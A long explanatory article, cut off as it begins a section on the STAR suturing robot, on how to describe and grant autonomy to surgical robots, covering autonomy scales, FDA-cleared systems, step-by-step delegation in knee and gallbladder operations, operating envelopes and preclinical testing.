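# Granting a surgical robot autonomy for a specific procedure

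## What it means for a surgical robot to act on its own

A surgical robot is a machine whose computer-controlled parts hold, position or move a surgical instrument. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared the first one, AESOP, in 1993. AESOP was an arm that positioned the endoscope, the camera through which the surgeon sees inside the body. Most later robots only carry out the movements of a surgeon's hands. A few plan part of an operation and then perform it while the surgeon watches, and laboratory machines have done longer stretches of surgery on animal tissue. Surgeons, hospital committees and regulators have to decide how much of an operation such a machine may do, and they first need a way of describing what a given robot does.

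The best-known surgical robot, the da Vinci, does not act on its own. The surgeon works the controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient reproduce the surgeon's movements, which engineers call teleoperation. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a 2021 review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, traces this arrangement to the da Vinci's arrival in 2000. The software may scale the surgeon's movements or filter out a tremor, but the surgeon directs every cut. By 2022, hospitals had installed almost 7,000 of these robots and surgeons had used them in more than 10 million operations, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022).

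Think Surgical's TSolution One prepares bone for an artificial knee or hip. Its planning software designs the cut around the patient's anatomy. Once the surgeon accepts the plan, the robot mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses these two machines to show the range of current practice. A committee told only that a department wants "a surgical robot" cannot know which of the two arrangements it would be approving.

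### Four functions

A working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization developed a vocabulary for describing autonomy. Its technical report, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), usually cited as IEC TR 60601-4-1, divides a task into four functions: generating options (such as possible lines for a cut), selecting one, executing it, and monitoring what happens to the tissue and the instruments. The human, the robot, or both can perform each function. Nagy and Haidegger explain that the machine's "degree of autonomy" depends on how all four functions are divided between them.

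With the da Vinci, the surgeon performs all four functions, and the robot only helps with execution. With the TSolution One, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and both monitor. With AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, the surgeon outlines the tissue on an ultrasound image and the robot cuts it.

Who selects can also depend on how finely one divides a single function. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) proposes an assistant robot, so far only a design, that would take an instruction such as pulling back a flap of mucosa with the forceps and work out how each instrument should move. The surgeon would select the task, and the robot would select among small movements, within safety limits that people had approved beforehand.

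| Robot | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot's instruments | Surgeon, with some help from the robot |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon, by outlining the tissue | Surgeon | Robot | Both |
| TSolution One | Robot | Surgeon, by revising or approving the plan | Robot | Both |
| Endoscopy copilot (a proposal) | Robot, from the surgeon's instruction | Surgeon for the task, robot for small movements | Robot | Both |

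The IEC report has limits as a tool for a hospital because it is non-binding guidance written for manufacturers, and IEC warns against using it as the basis for a test procedure. It offers three ways of scoring a machine (in words, with a yes or no for each function, or with weights) and works through examples that include a bone-reshaping robot, a teleoperated robot and an automated external defibrillator. Few people would call a defibrillator a robot, but the working group noted that a good deal of other equipment has some degree of autonomy, as all medical robots do. The report also recommends dropping the word "automatic" for such machines and taking care with "autonomous", which people use to mean highly autonomous without specifying the degree. IEC (2017) states that the text will remain unchanged until 2028.

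### Six levels

Most of the literature skips the four functions and gives a single number. The scale comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, an editorial that took its cue from the levels of automation for cars and offered six of them for discussion:

- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots here, including those that scale the surgeon's movements.
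- Level 1, robot assistance. The human keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the movement. An example is a virtual fixture, a boundary in the software that holds the instrument away from a structure it should not touch.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The human starts a task and the robot performs it. The surgeon shows where a running suture should go, the robot sews, and the surgeon steps in if necessary.
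- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot produces the plan, and a human chooses among its plans or approves the one it has picked. The editorial's own example is a powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move. A surgical one, from Attanasio and colleagues, is a robot that finds the stitch positions itself in live images and then sews.
- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. Yang and colleagues compare it with a resident, a surgeon in training, who performs the operation under an attending surgeon.
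- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot does the entire operation and needs no human. In 2017 the editorial called this science fiction, and *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) still reports that nobody has achieved it.

Two of the boundaries are fairly clear. The surgeon steers continuously at level 1 but gives discrete orders at level 2. At level 2 the surgeon still has to provide the details of the plan, which the robot begins to supply at level 3. The line between levels 3 and 4 is harder to draw. The comparison with a resident helps somewhat, because residents make decisions as they go and the attending surgeon steps in when a decision looks wrong, rather than approving a complete plan and then watching the resident follow it.

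### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

Lee and colleagues applied a version of this scale to the robots on the American market. In March and again in December 2023, they searched two FDA databases for decisions from January 2015 onwards, along with the FDA's register of device identifiers. Removing duplicates left 37,981 records, which one researcher screened using the FDA's summaries and the websites of manufacturers and distributors. This yielded 49 distinct robots. The count excludes robots for radiotherapy and focused ultrasound because they need no incision.

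Of the 49 robots, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, the highest level any of them reached. The three at level 3 were the TSolution One, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for taking biopsies of the prostate, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplantation. The FDA first cleared the TSolution One in 2015 and the other two in 2011, so no new robot reached level 3 between 2016 and the end of 2023.

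Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical testing data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The more autonomous robots were therefore more likely to have been tested in patients, as they should be, but these counts don't measure how good the trials were or include what they found.

The figures count robot models, not operations. Successive generations of the da Vinci count as one robot, with the same weight as a machine that a handful of hospitals own. The levels also rest partly on manufacturers' descriptions of their own products, which can be promotional. For example, three companies advertised machine learning on their websites that the FDA's summaries of their robots did not mention.

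The count is also nearly three years old, so it leaves out anything the FDA has cleared since December 2023. No newer count seems to have replaced it, and two reviews from 2026, *The robotic PIANO* and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, still rely on it.

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. But by Lee and colleagues' definitions, seven of the 49 systems did not. The draft guidance listed in the FDA's September news, *CDRH New* (2026), keeps that term. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the agency also plans a separate workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities.

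### One robot, several levels

Sources differ on whether the da Vinci belongs at level 0 or level 1. Yang and colleagues and Attanasio and colleagues put teleoperation at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1 because they keep level 0 for operations without a robot. The disagreement continued in 2026, when *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* put most commercial systems at level 0 and the thoracic review of the same month put most of them at level 1. This does little harm, since everyone agrees about what the machine does.

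Robots that cut bone have been placed at different levels. Lee and colleagues place the TSolution One at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, a perspective article by Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), places robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser surgery that corrects eyesight. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classifies robots that drill the jawbone for dental implants at level 2 at most, including a model that travels to the site and drills by itself once the clinician has set the path in and out.

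Some of this spread reflects real differences between the systems. In the dental systems the clinician draws up the plan, whereas the TSolution One's software designs it, and that is the difference between levels 2 and 3. Level 4 is harder to defend. Gumbs and colleagues describe laser eye surgery as a procedure in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the laser then runs a programmed sequence. That is level 2 on Lee and colleagues' definitions. Their level 4 requires a robot to choose the plan, adjust it during the operation and be able to finish without help, and nothing in the description of the laser or the bone mill comes close to meeting those requirements. Gumbs and colleagues ask whether a machine or a hand changes the tissue, while Yang and Lee ask mainly who makes the decisions. Both questions are fair and matter to patients, but a single number can't represent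 both answers.

Attanasio and colleagues would probably not call the laser autonomous. They distinguish automatic machines, which behave predictably, make small corrections and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan. The IEC report advises against the word "autonomous", but the distinction is still useful in an operating room, where someone needs to know beforehand whether the robot will stop or make a new plan if the anatomy isn't as expected.

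Even people who use the same six levels draw the lines between them differently. For example, a robot might work out several plans, pick the best and show the surgeon only that one. Yang and colleagues explicitly allow this at level 3, provided that a human approves the choice. Lee and colleagues describe a level 3 robot as one that proposes strategies for the surgeon to select or revise, and they list picking the best plan and waiting for approval among the marks of level 4. Calling a robot "level 3" therefore doesn't establish whether the surgeon chooses between plans or only approves one, which matters to anyone who relies on the surgeon's approval as a safeguard.

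Writers who repeat an autonomy label can also misdescribe the robots it was given to. The thoracic review repeats Lee and colleagues' figure of 6% of robots at level 3, then says that these robots can suture or manipulate tissue autonomously. In fact, they mill bone, help to take biopsies and harvest hair. A surgeon who trusted the review would wrongly believe that the FDA had already cleared robots to suture by themselves.

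### Writing down what the robot may do

The remedy is to write the permission in terms of functions and steps, and to use the level only as shorthand. A step is a part of the operation with a defined start, a defined end and a test of success, such as clipping a duct. A delegation gives the robot authority over a stated function in a stated step of a stated procedure, under stated conditions. For the bone preparation step of a knee replacement, a delegation might allow the robot to generate a cutting plan from the patient's scan, and to mill the bone once the surgeon has corrected the plan where necessary and selected it. Robot and surgeon would both monitor the milling, the surgeon could stop it at any moment, and the robot could not alter the plan without fresh approval. The permission can also give the level for colleagues who think in those terms, as long as it names the scale, as in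 "level 3 on Lee and colleagues' scale".

Several recent reviews give much the same advice. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting separately what the robot can sense, plan and execute, what its software recommends, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves it, can override it and is responsible for it. *The robotic PIANO* recommends describing the robot "by function and level" and listing, for each automated function, the conditions it requires, how it can fail, a plan for handing back control and a named supervisor. Nobody appears to have tested whether committees that follow these recommendations make better decisions. But a committee would need this information anyway, and an autonomy level provides none of it.

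A level of autonomy also doesn't measure danger. Lee and colleagues write of their own scale that "risk is ultimately procedure-specific". Among their three robots at level 3, a mistake by the hair robot spoils some grafts, a mistake in a biopsy plan may miss a tumour, and a badly milled bone has to carry an implant for years. Nagy and Haidegger try to capture part of this difference with two further scales, one for the surroundings and one for the task. Bone, which keeps its shape, is an easier environment than soft tissue, and living tissue that moves with breath and pulse is harder still. Removing dead tissue counts as a simple surgical task, suturing as an advanced one, and stopping an acute bleed as a complex one.

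The FDA proposes a similar approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices in a discussion paper, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The agency would rate a device separately on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences of an error would be. More autonomy can make a procedure safer, and IEC lists lower overall risk among the reasons for building it in. But IEC also points to aviation, where designers often added autonomy as a safety measure, yet it has been a major contributor to fatal accidents.

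So a committee has to decide on one procedure at a time, even when the machine is the same. The TSolution One works on both knees and hips, and a committee that is satisfied with its use on knees still has to consider its use on hips.

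## Dividing an operation into steps and choosing which to hand over

Risk varies within an operation as well as between operations. During a gallbladder removal, a badly aimed camera delays the operation by a few seconds, while cutting the wrong duct can leave the patient needing major reconstructive surgery. A committee that has chosen a procedure must therefore still divide it into steps and decide what the robot may do in each.

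### Phases, steps and decisions

The largest parts of an operation are phases, such as gaining access, doing the main work and closing, and each phase contains several steps. The surgeon also makes decisions along the way, such as whether to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. Decisions need a separate list because they often fall in the middle of a step, and a robot permitted to carry out the whole step may end up making them by default.

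The description of a step needs a start condition, an end condition, a success test and a worst error. The start condition is what has to be true before the robot moves, and the end condition is what has to be true for it to stop. The success test is what somebody checks to judge whether the result is good. It is separate from the end condition because a clip applier has finished once its jaws have closed, even if the duct is not between them. The worst error is the most harmful thing that could plausibly go wrong, and it is often rarer than most errors in a test log. Its entry should include how the team would notice the error and what a repair would involve.

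Engineers who automate surgical tasks already write much of this down. In *AGRO-SUVIDE*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated debridement, the removal of dead or infected tissue from a wound. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory system that runs on retired da Vinci hardware, and replaced the wound with bits of foam in a sticky gel. Their software divides one expert demonstration into skills such as lifting a fragment and cutting it free. Each skill has conditions for starting, conditions for finishing, and a time limit. A lift, for example, counts as complete only when the gripper has risen at least 29 mm. If a check fails, the robot tries again instead of moving on.

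These are good engineering checks, but they aren't enough for a patient. Jin and colleagues point out that a single overlooked fragment can cause a dangerous infection, yet they assume that every fragment is at least partly visible. A robot could pass all of its own checks and still leave a buried fragment behind. The clinical success test would have to include a search of the wound by someone or something other than the camera that guided the robot.

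How finely a committee should divide the procedure depends partly on how failures accumulate over repeated steps. If a robot succeeds at each repetition with probability p, and the failures are independent, it completes n repetitions in a row with probability pⁿ. Jin and colleagues' robot removed a single fragment 85% of the time, so it should remove three in a row 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time. They measured 60%. If a person can step in once, and this always rescues the attempt, the expected success rate rises to 0.85³ + 3 × 0.15 × 0.85², or about 94%. They measured 95%. A long sequence without checks is therefore much less reliable than any of its parts, and a single well-placed human check recovers most of the loss.

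*STITCH 2.0* (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in suturing, where researchers have automated several subtasks with success rates above 90%, but reliability falls when they chain them together. So each step should end where the surgeon can inspect the result and still change course, and a step should always end just before anything irreversible. With finer divisions, the surgeon would have to approve dozens of trivial movements and would probably stop checking them.

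### What makes a step suitable

A surgical plan stays valid for longer when the tissue keeps its shape. A robot can use a scan taken weeks earlier to mill a bone because the bone still has the same shape. Soft tissue may no longer match its scan once someone has pulled or cut it. *SurgAM* (2026) notes that even advanced systems often track markers on the tissue or match the anatomy to a plan made before the operation, which leaves them vulnerable to unexpected deformation. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of the procedures supported by FDA-cleared robots with some autonomy involve hard tissue. Work on tumours in soft organs is much less advanced, and *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three studies in which a robot removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass by itself.

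Good sensing matters because a robot can't avoid an error that it can't detect. According to Khanna and colleagues, a sensor used inside a patient must be tiny and accurate, survive sterilisation, heat and electrical currents, and leave the instrument free to move. Even in a laboratory, ordinary objects can be hard to locate. When Hari and colleagues' robot sewed an artificial wound 9 mm wide, its raw estimate of where the needle's ends were could be wrong by 3 to 5 mm, so they added a filter that combined several measurements. For any step where no signal would show the robot that it was about to commit the worst error, a human has to monitor for that error.

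Surgeons can measure the results of some steps within seconds, for example by laying a probe on a freshly cut bone and comparing the surface with the plan. Other problems appear later, such as when a join between two pieces of bowel looks perfect but leaks after several days. When a result is delayed, neither the robot nor the surgeon can correct the error during the operation, and the hospital needs many more patients before it learns whether the robot does the step well.

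Errors that can be undone are the safest to learn from. In camera control, for example, the surgeon can move the camera back. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants, about 70% of which concerned guiding the endoscope. The review attributes this focus to the effort of controlling the camera manually, and many of the studies reported a lower workload for the surgeon. But all the evaluations used simulations, artificial models or tissue outside the body, so they provide little evidence about what happens when blood covers the lens.

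Bone milling can't be undone, which counts against giving it to the robot. It is still a reasonable step to hand over because the bone holds its shape, the surgeon can inspect the plan beforehand, and the result is easy to measure. The criteria have to be weighed together, since doing badly on one doesn't always rule a step out.

The faster an error can cause harm, the less a supervising surgeon can protect the patient, because people need time to notice the error and take over. A cutter that strays slowly through bone may leave enough time, but an instrument that tears an artery does not. For steps where harm can happen that quickly, supervision is a poor safeguard, and the protection has to come from a boundary that the robot can't cross or from leaving the step to the surgeon.

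Variation between surgeons can be a reason for or against delegating a step, depending on why they differ. Hari and colleagues note that suturing quality varies widely and that fatigue increases errors, so a robot that sutured consistently well could help the patients of weaker or more tired surgeons. But surgeons also differ because they disagree about what a good result is or prefer to work in different ways. Colan and colleagues found that matching individual surgeons' preferences was a challenge in 20 of their 32 studies. Where surgeons disagree about the goal, automating the step requires choosing one goal over another, and somebody should make that choice openly.

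Finally, there may be too few skilled surgeons. *SutureBot* (2025) cites estimates that 67% of the world's population lacks access to surgical care and that the United States will be short of between 10,100 and 19,900 surgical specialists by 2036. Its own suturing robot performed well below expert surgeons. A robot that needs a qualified surgeon throughout the operation frees that surgeon to treat other patients only if it shortens the operation or lets the surgeon supervise from a distance.

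There appears to be no accepted formula for combining these considerations. A sensible order is to ask first whether the robot can do the step safely, which depends on the tissue, the sensing, the success test, and how quickly and permanently an error does harm, and then to use variation and scarcity to judge whether delegation is worth the trouble. Khanna and colleagues borrow the "Weizenbaum test" of whether a system is useful rather than merely possible. A competent robot may fail this test at a hospital whose surgeons already do the step well and quickly.

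### Example: bone cutting in knee replacement

In a total knee replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ends of the thigh bone (femur) and shin bone (tibia) and fits metal and plastic parts in their place. The allocation of steps below is an example and assumes a robot like the TSolution One.

| Step | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the joint | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Damage to a ligament or tendon |
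| Match the bone to the scan | Robot, by listing points to touch | Surgeon, by accepting the match | Surgeon touches the points, robot computes the match | Both | A false match, which misplaces every later cut |
| Mill the femur | Robot | Surgeon, by revising or approving the plan | Robot | Both | A misplaced cut, or the cutter entering soft tissue |
| Mill the tibia | Robot | Surgeon, by revising or approving the plan | Robot | Both | Injury to the artery behind the knee |
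| Test the fit and ligament tension | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's measurements | Accepting an unstable knee |
| Fix the implant and close | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | A loose or badly seated implant |

Matching the bone to the scan, which engineers call registration, deserves at least as much attention as the milling, which gets most of it. Registration gives the robot the position of the real bone. If it is wrong, the robot will cut precisely but in the wrong place, and its own record might still show that everything went to plan. The success test should therefore be independent of the robot's calculation. The surgeon touches several points on the bone that the robot didn't use for the match and checks that they lie where the scan shows them.

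The surgeon still chooses the plan, partly because knee surgeons disagree about how the new joint should line up. Some aim for a straight leg, others for the alignment the patient had before the arthritis. The surgeon also remains responsible for ligament tension in this example, because ligaments are soft tissue and their tension depends on how the surgeon has released them during the operation, which a scan taken beforehand can't show.

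### The operating envelope

The allocation holds only within an operating envelope, which specifies the patients, anatomy, equipment and conditions for which there is reason to trust it. Researchers usually state their envelopes as assumptions. Hari and colleagues assumed a semicircular needle of known radius, enough thread, no tangles at the start, a straight raised wound at right angles to the cameras, and calibrated equipment. Their results apply within those limits. Closing a curved wound on a moving abdomen is a different task, even though a surgeon would call both suturing.

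The following envelope for the two milling steps in the knee is also illustrative. A hospital would have to take the details and numerical limits from the robot's labelling and test data.

- **Included patients:** adults having their first total replacement of this knee for arthritis, with enough sound bone to support the planned implant.
- **Exclusions:** active infection; an earlier replacement of the same knee; metal that distorts the scan or lies in the cutter's path; bone too weak to hold the fixing pins; a deformity or loss of bone outside the range on which the manufacturer tested the planning software.
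- **Required images:** a CT scan of the correct leg, made to the manufacturer's protocol in the last six months, with no fracture or bone surgery since.
- **Required before cutting:** a plan that the surgeon has approved for this patient; a leg held firmly in place; check points within the permitted error; conventional cutting guides in the room.
- **Conditions that end the delegation:** the bone moves relative to the robot by more than the permitted amount; a check point fails; the cutter meets metal, a cyst or unexpectedly soft bone; the surgeon loses sight of the cutter or has to attend to something else; tracking or power fails; anyone wants to change the plan.

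The robot can enforce only some of these limits. Khanna and colleagues give the example of AquaBeam, a prostate robot that can't operate outside the contours, angle and depth the surgeon defines. A knee robot can stop when the bone moves, but it doesn't detect that the patient has an infection or that the surgeon has turned to talk to the anaesthetist. Each limit in the envelope therefore needs a named person or a named robot function to check it.

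The team also needs a plan for ending the delegation early, when the femur may be only half milled. In this example the robot stops the cutter and withdraws it if the way is clear. The surgeon then either repeats the registration and approves the plan again, or finishes with the conventional guides. The guides therefore belong in the envelope, because a team that has to send for them during the operation has no fallback ready.

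### Example: finding and clipping a duct in gallbladder removal

The gallbladder drains through the cystic duct into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the organ. Mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct is the disaster to avoid. The two steps below are consecutive and involve the same few centimetres of tissue.

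| | Identify the cystic duct | Clip the cystic duct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The surgeon has cleared fat and scar tissue from around the duct and artery | The surgeon has marked the duct and the tissue has not moved since |
| End | The surgeon marks one structure as the duct and one as the artery | The clips are closed and the applier has let go |
| Success test | Only two structures enter the gallbladder, with its lower part freed from the liver | Each clip spans the whole duct and holds nothing else |
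| Worst error | Marking the main bile duct | A clip that slips and lets bile leak, or that catches the main bile duct |
| How the team would notice | Perhaps not until the patient falls ill | Often by looking at the clip, though it may slip later |

The success test for identification is the critical view of safety. Inflammation can make this view hard to obtain, and anatomy differs between patients. The next steps would also look normal after a wrong identification, because the robot would place perfect clips on the wrong duct and pass its success test for clipping. Once the right duct has been identified, clipping it is a much better step to hand over, because it is a short movement towards a marked target and the surgeon can inspect the result before anyone cuts.

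An illustrative allocation for the operation follows from this.

| Step | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim the camera | Robot | Robot, within limits that the surgeon sets | Robot | Surgeon |
| Expose the duct and artery | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Identify the duct and artery | Surgeon, with suggestions from the robot | Surgeon | Surgeon, by marking them on the screen | Surgeon and a colleague |
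| Clip the duct and artery | Robot, by proposing clip positions | Surgeon | Robot | Both |
| Cut between the clips | Robot, by proposing the line | Surgeon, with a fresh approval | Robot | Both |
| Free the gallbladder from the liver | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Check for bleeding and leaking bile | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |

Cutting the duct requires separate approval because it cannot be undone, whereas a surgeon can often remove a misplaced clip. The surgeon still frees the gallbladder because this involves dissecting soft tissue beside the liver, which can bleed.

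Dividing an operation into steps also helps in reading research. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports success on all eight gallbladders tested ex vivo, and *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* (Iversen, 2025) lists identifying ducts among the robot's 17 tasks. But *ARTS* (2026) describes the same work as the clipping and cutting phase of the operation. A committee would want to know how much of the identification the robot did, and how much a person had already done by exposing the duct.

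### Which procedures researchers expect to come first

In December 2025, surgeons, engineers, companies and federal agencies met in Indianapolis to discuss where autonomy could go next. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports that they expected it to advance first in standardised, repetitive procedures with good imaging and predictable geometry. They named joint replacement, spinal instrumentation and neurosurgery that guides an instrument to a target located on a scan. They expected work with catheters and biopsy needles, and some subtasks of keyhole surgery, to follow.

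The workshop's forecast for individual tasks is more useful to a committee than its list of specialties. The short-term list includes camera control, bone cutting, needle placement and suturing along a predefined path. The long-term list includes soft-tissue dissection, control of bleeding, complex joins between vessels or bowel, and decisions that depend on what the surgeon finds. Suturing appears on both lists, depending on whether someone has already decided where the stitches go.

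This forecast is informed but fairly quick opinion. Each group had 30 minutes for its questions, and Wachs reports no vote or count of who agreed. Employees of Intuitive and Zimmer Biomet, which sell surgical robots, took part. The forecast agrees with what the FDA has already cleared and with the reasoning about rigid tissue, so it is believable but not very surprising.

A second list, of operations the participants thought robots could easily expand into, is harder to accept. It includes thyroid surgery, hernia repair and breast-conserving surgery, because the participants considered their anatomy predictable and their workflow repetitive. All three involve soft tissue. In thyroid surgery, the nerves that control the vocal cords run close behind the gland, and in breast-conserving surgery, the surgeon has to remove a tumour whose edge may be invisible. Parts of these operations might suit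 a robot, but a repetitive workflow doesn't make the dangerous steps easier.

### Automating subtasks or the whole procedure

In 2024, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive Surgical proposed "augmented dexterity", in which robots take over subtasks and surgeons make the decisions. According to CITRIS's *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*, the robot would overlay its planned movements on the live image, and the surgeon would give final approval and watch closely. Hari and colleagues add that the surgeon must be ready to take over immediately. The aim, according to the abstract reproduced in SurgRob's *Article intro* (2024), is to raise good surgeons to the level of the best.

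The best evidence for this approach is how much a few human interventions improve the results. Hari and colleagues' robot closed an average of 74.4% of the wound by itself over 15 trials, and all of it with up to two human interventions. The debridement robot similarly improved from 60% to 95% with one intervention. A robot has had the least chance to learn from rare problems, so it makes sense to keep somebody in the room who can recognise them. The workshop participants agreed that shared control was the most realistic model for the near future.

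Augmented dexterity has weaknesses too. These results come from gel and artificial wounds, and Guthart's company sells robots built around a surgeon at a console. A subtask can also come to include decisions that a person used to make. A person specified where each stitch should enter and leave in the first version of Hari and colleagues' system, but the software works this out in the second. Stitch placement affects healing, so what looks like a technical upgrade moved a decision from the human to the robot. Goldberg and Guthart's approval stage would catch such changes if the surgeon knows which decisions the plan now contains.

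Others want robots to perform the whole operation. Kim and colleagues next hope to perform a complete autonomous surgery, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. The largest investment comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), an agency of the US health department. It announced contracts worth up to $175.3 million over five years for seven teams on 12 August 2026, the date given by Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026). The goal is for robots to perform entire interventions "without direct human input".

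Four of the teams are building robots for thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter through the arteries to remove a clot from the brain. They are Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo, and the University of California, San Diego. Magnendo steers a guidewire with a magnet, while San Diego's soft robot lengthens itself along the vessel. Kitware, a software company, will build a shared simulator for testing all four robots. The remaining two teams are making microbots. Stanford has up to $27.2 million for an untethered magnetic device that breaks up and extracts clots (Stanford University, 2026). Berkeley's robot crawls on suction cups to take samples from the sinuses or relieve pressure in the brain.

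Stroke is the strongest case for automating every step of a procedure. ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* puts the number of Americans eligible for a thrombectomy at 335,000 a year, of whom only 12% get one. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can do the procedure, and the agency estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability. A robot that needs a thrombectomy specialist at the bedside is useless to a hospital that has none. For these patients the alternative is late treatment or none, so a robot somewhat worse than a specialist could still leave them better off.

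The step is difficult to hand over because arteries bend and move, a perforation in the brain does harm within moments, and the local hospital may have nobody who can take over. A surgeon can pull a catheter back, but an untethered device that fails in an artery would need some other means of retrieval. But an X-ray with contrast dye shows quickly whether blood is flowing again, so success is easier to measure than in much of surgery. ARPA-H's figures describe the need, but not how much of it a robot could meet. A hospital would still have to diagnose the stroke, image the vessels, get the robot into an artery and care for the patient afterwards.

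The programme's two milestones are more modest than its goal, and neither requires treating a living patient. After 24 months, the teams must show autonomous capabilities on a bench or in a biological model. After 60 months, in 2031, they must show complete autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends a good deal on where the robot will work. The case for augmented dexterity is stronger in a hospital with a qualified surgeon in the room, because the surgeon's help is available and evidently valuable. The case for whole-procedure autonomy is strongest where no such surgeon can arrive in time. That reasoning doesn't justify leaving the same robot unsupervised at a large centre with its own thrombectomy team.

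## Testing the robot before it operates on patients

Once a committee has picked a step to hand over, it needs evidence that the robot can do it. Before the robot operates on patients, that evidence comes from computer simulation, artificial models of tissue (phantoms), animal tissue outside the body, and live animals. Developers usually test in that order because each setting tends to be more realistic and more expensive than the last. The robot's success rate often falls from one setting to the next.

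### What each setting can show

| Setting | Good for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of cheap attempts, including dangerous ones | Whatever the programmers didn't model |
| Phantom | Repeating the same anatomy, so that robot and surgeon face the same task | The variety of real tissue, and usually bleeding |
| Ex vivo tissue | Real tissue that differs from one specimen to the next | Blood flow, breathing and healing |
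| Live animal | Bleeding, breathing, swelling and healing, all at once | Human anatomy and disease, and large numbers |

Most of the evidence on robots that learn comes from simulation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of robots that learn by trial and error or from recorded demonstrations. Only seven of the studies compared performance in simulation with performance on real hardware. In those seven, success rates on real hardware ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Because the gap varies so much, a robot's success rate in simulation is a poor guide to its success rate on real hardware.

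Simulation is more useful for finding out how a robot fails before anyone tries it on an animal. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator that generates video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement. Its developers ran the control software of SRT-H, Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot, in it and compared the results with the real robot's results on pig tissue. The success rates were almost identical over nine trials. In some of the simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct, or the robot grabbed and cut the wrong tube.

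The scoring is more useful to engineers than to a hospital, though. The developers ran each trial three times in the simulator, collected six judgements and called the trial a success if more than half were favourable. That is a reasonable way to estimate average performance, but a committee worried about the worst error would want to count every wrong cut, including those in trials scored as successes.

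Test materials don't follow a strict order of realism either. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* tested its kidney robot on hydrogel phantoms because a real kidney collapses without blood pressure to hold its shape. Phantoms can also imitate some conditions in a living body, such as breathing, which a platform simulates by moving the phantom up and down. But they reproduce only the conditions the engineers thought to include. In a live animal, blood can hide the target and dirty the lens at the same time, and the bleeding gets worse while the robot waits.

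What the robot does to the tissue also matters. Nagy and Haidegger rank tasks that change how soft tissue is connected, such as cutting, highest on a five-point scale of clinical realism. A robot that has only pushed and pulled at fresh liver has passed an easier test than one that has cut it. Even a live pig is an imperfect stand-in for a patient, because laboratory pigs are usually young and healthy, while a person who needs gallbladder surgery may have years of scarring around the duct.

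### STAR: sewing to a computed plan

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together. Surgeons call the join an anastomosis, and a leak from it can be fatal. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that works through keyhole incisions. One robotic arm holds a suturing tool and another holds the cameras.

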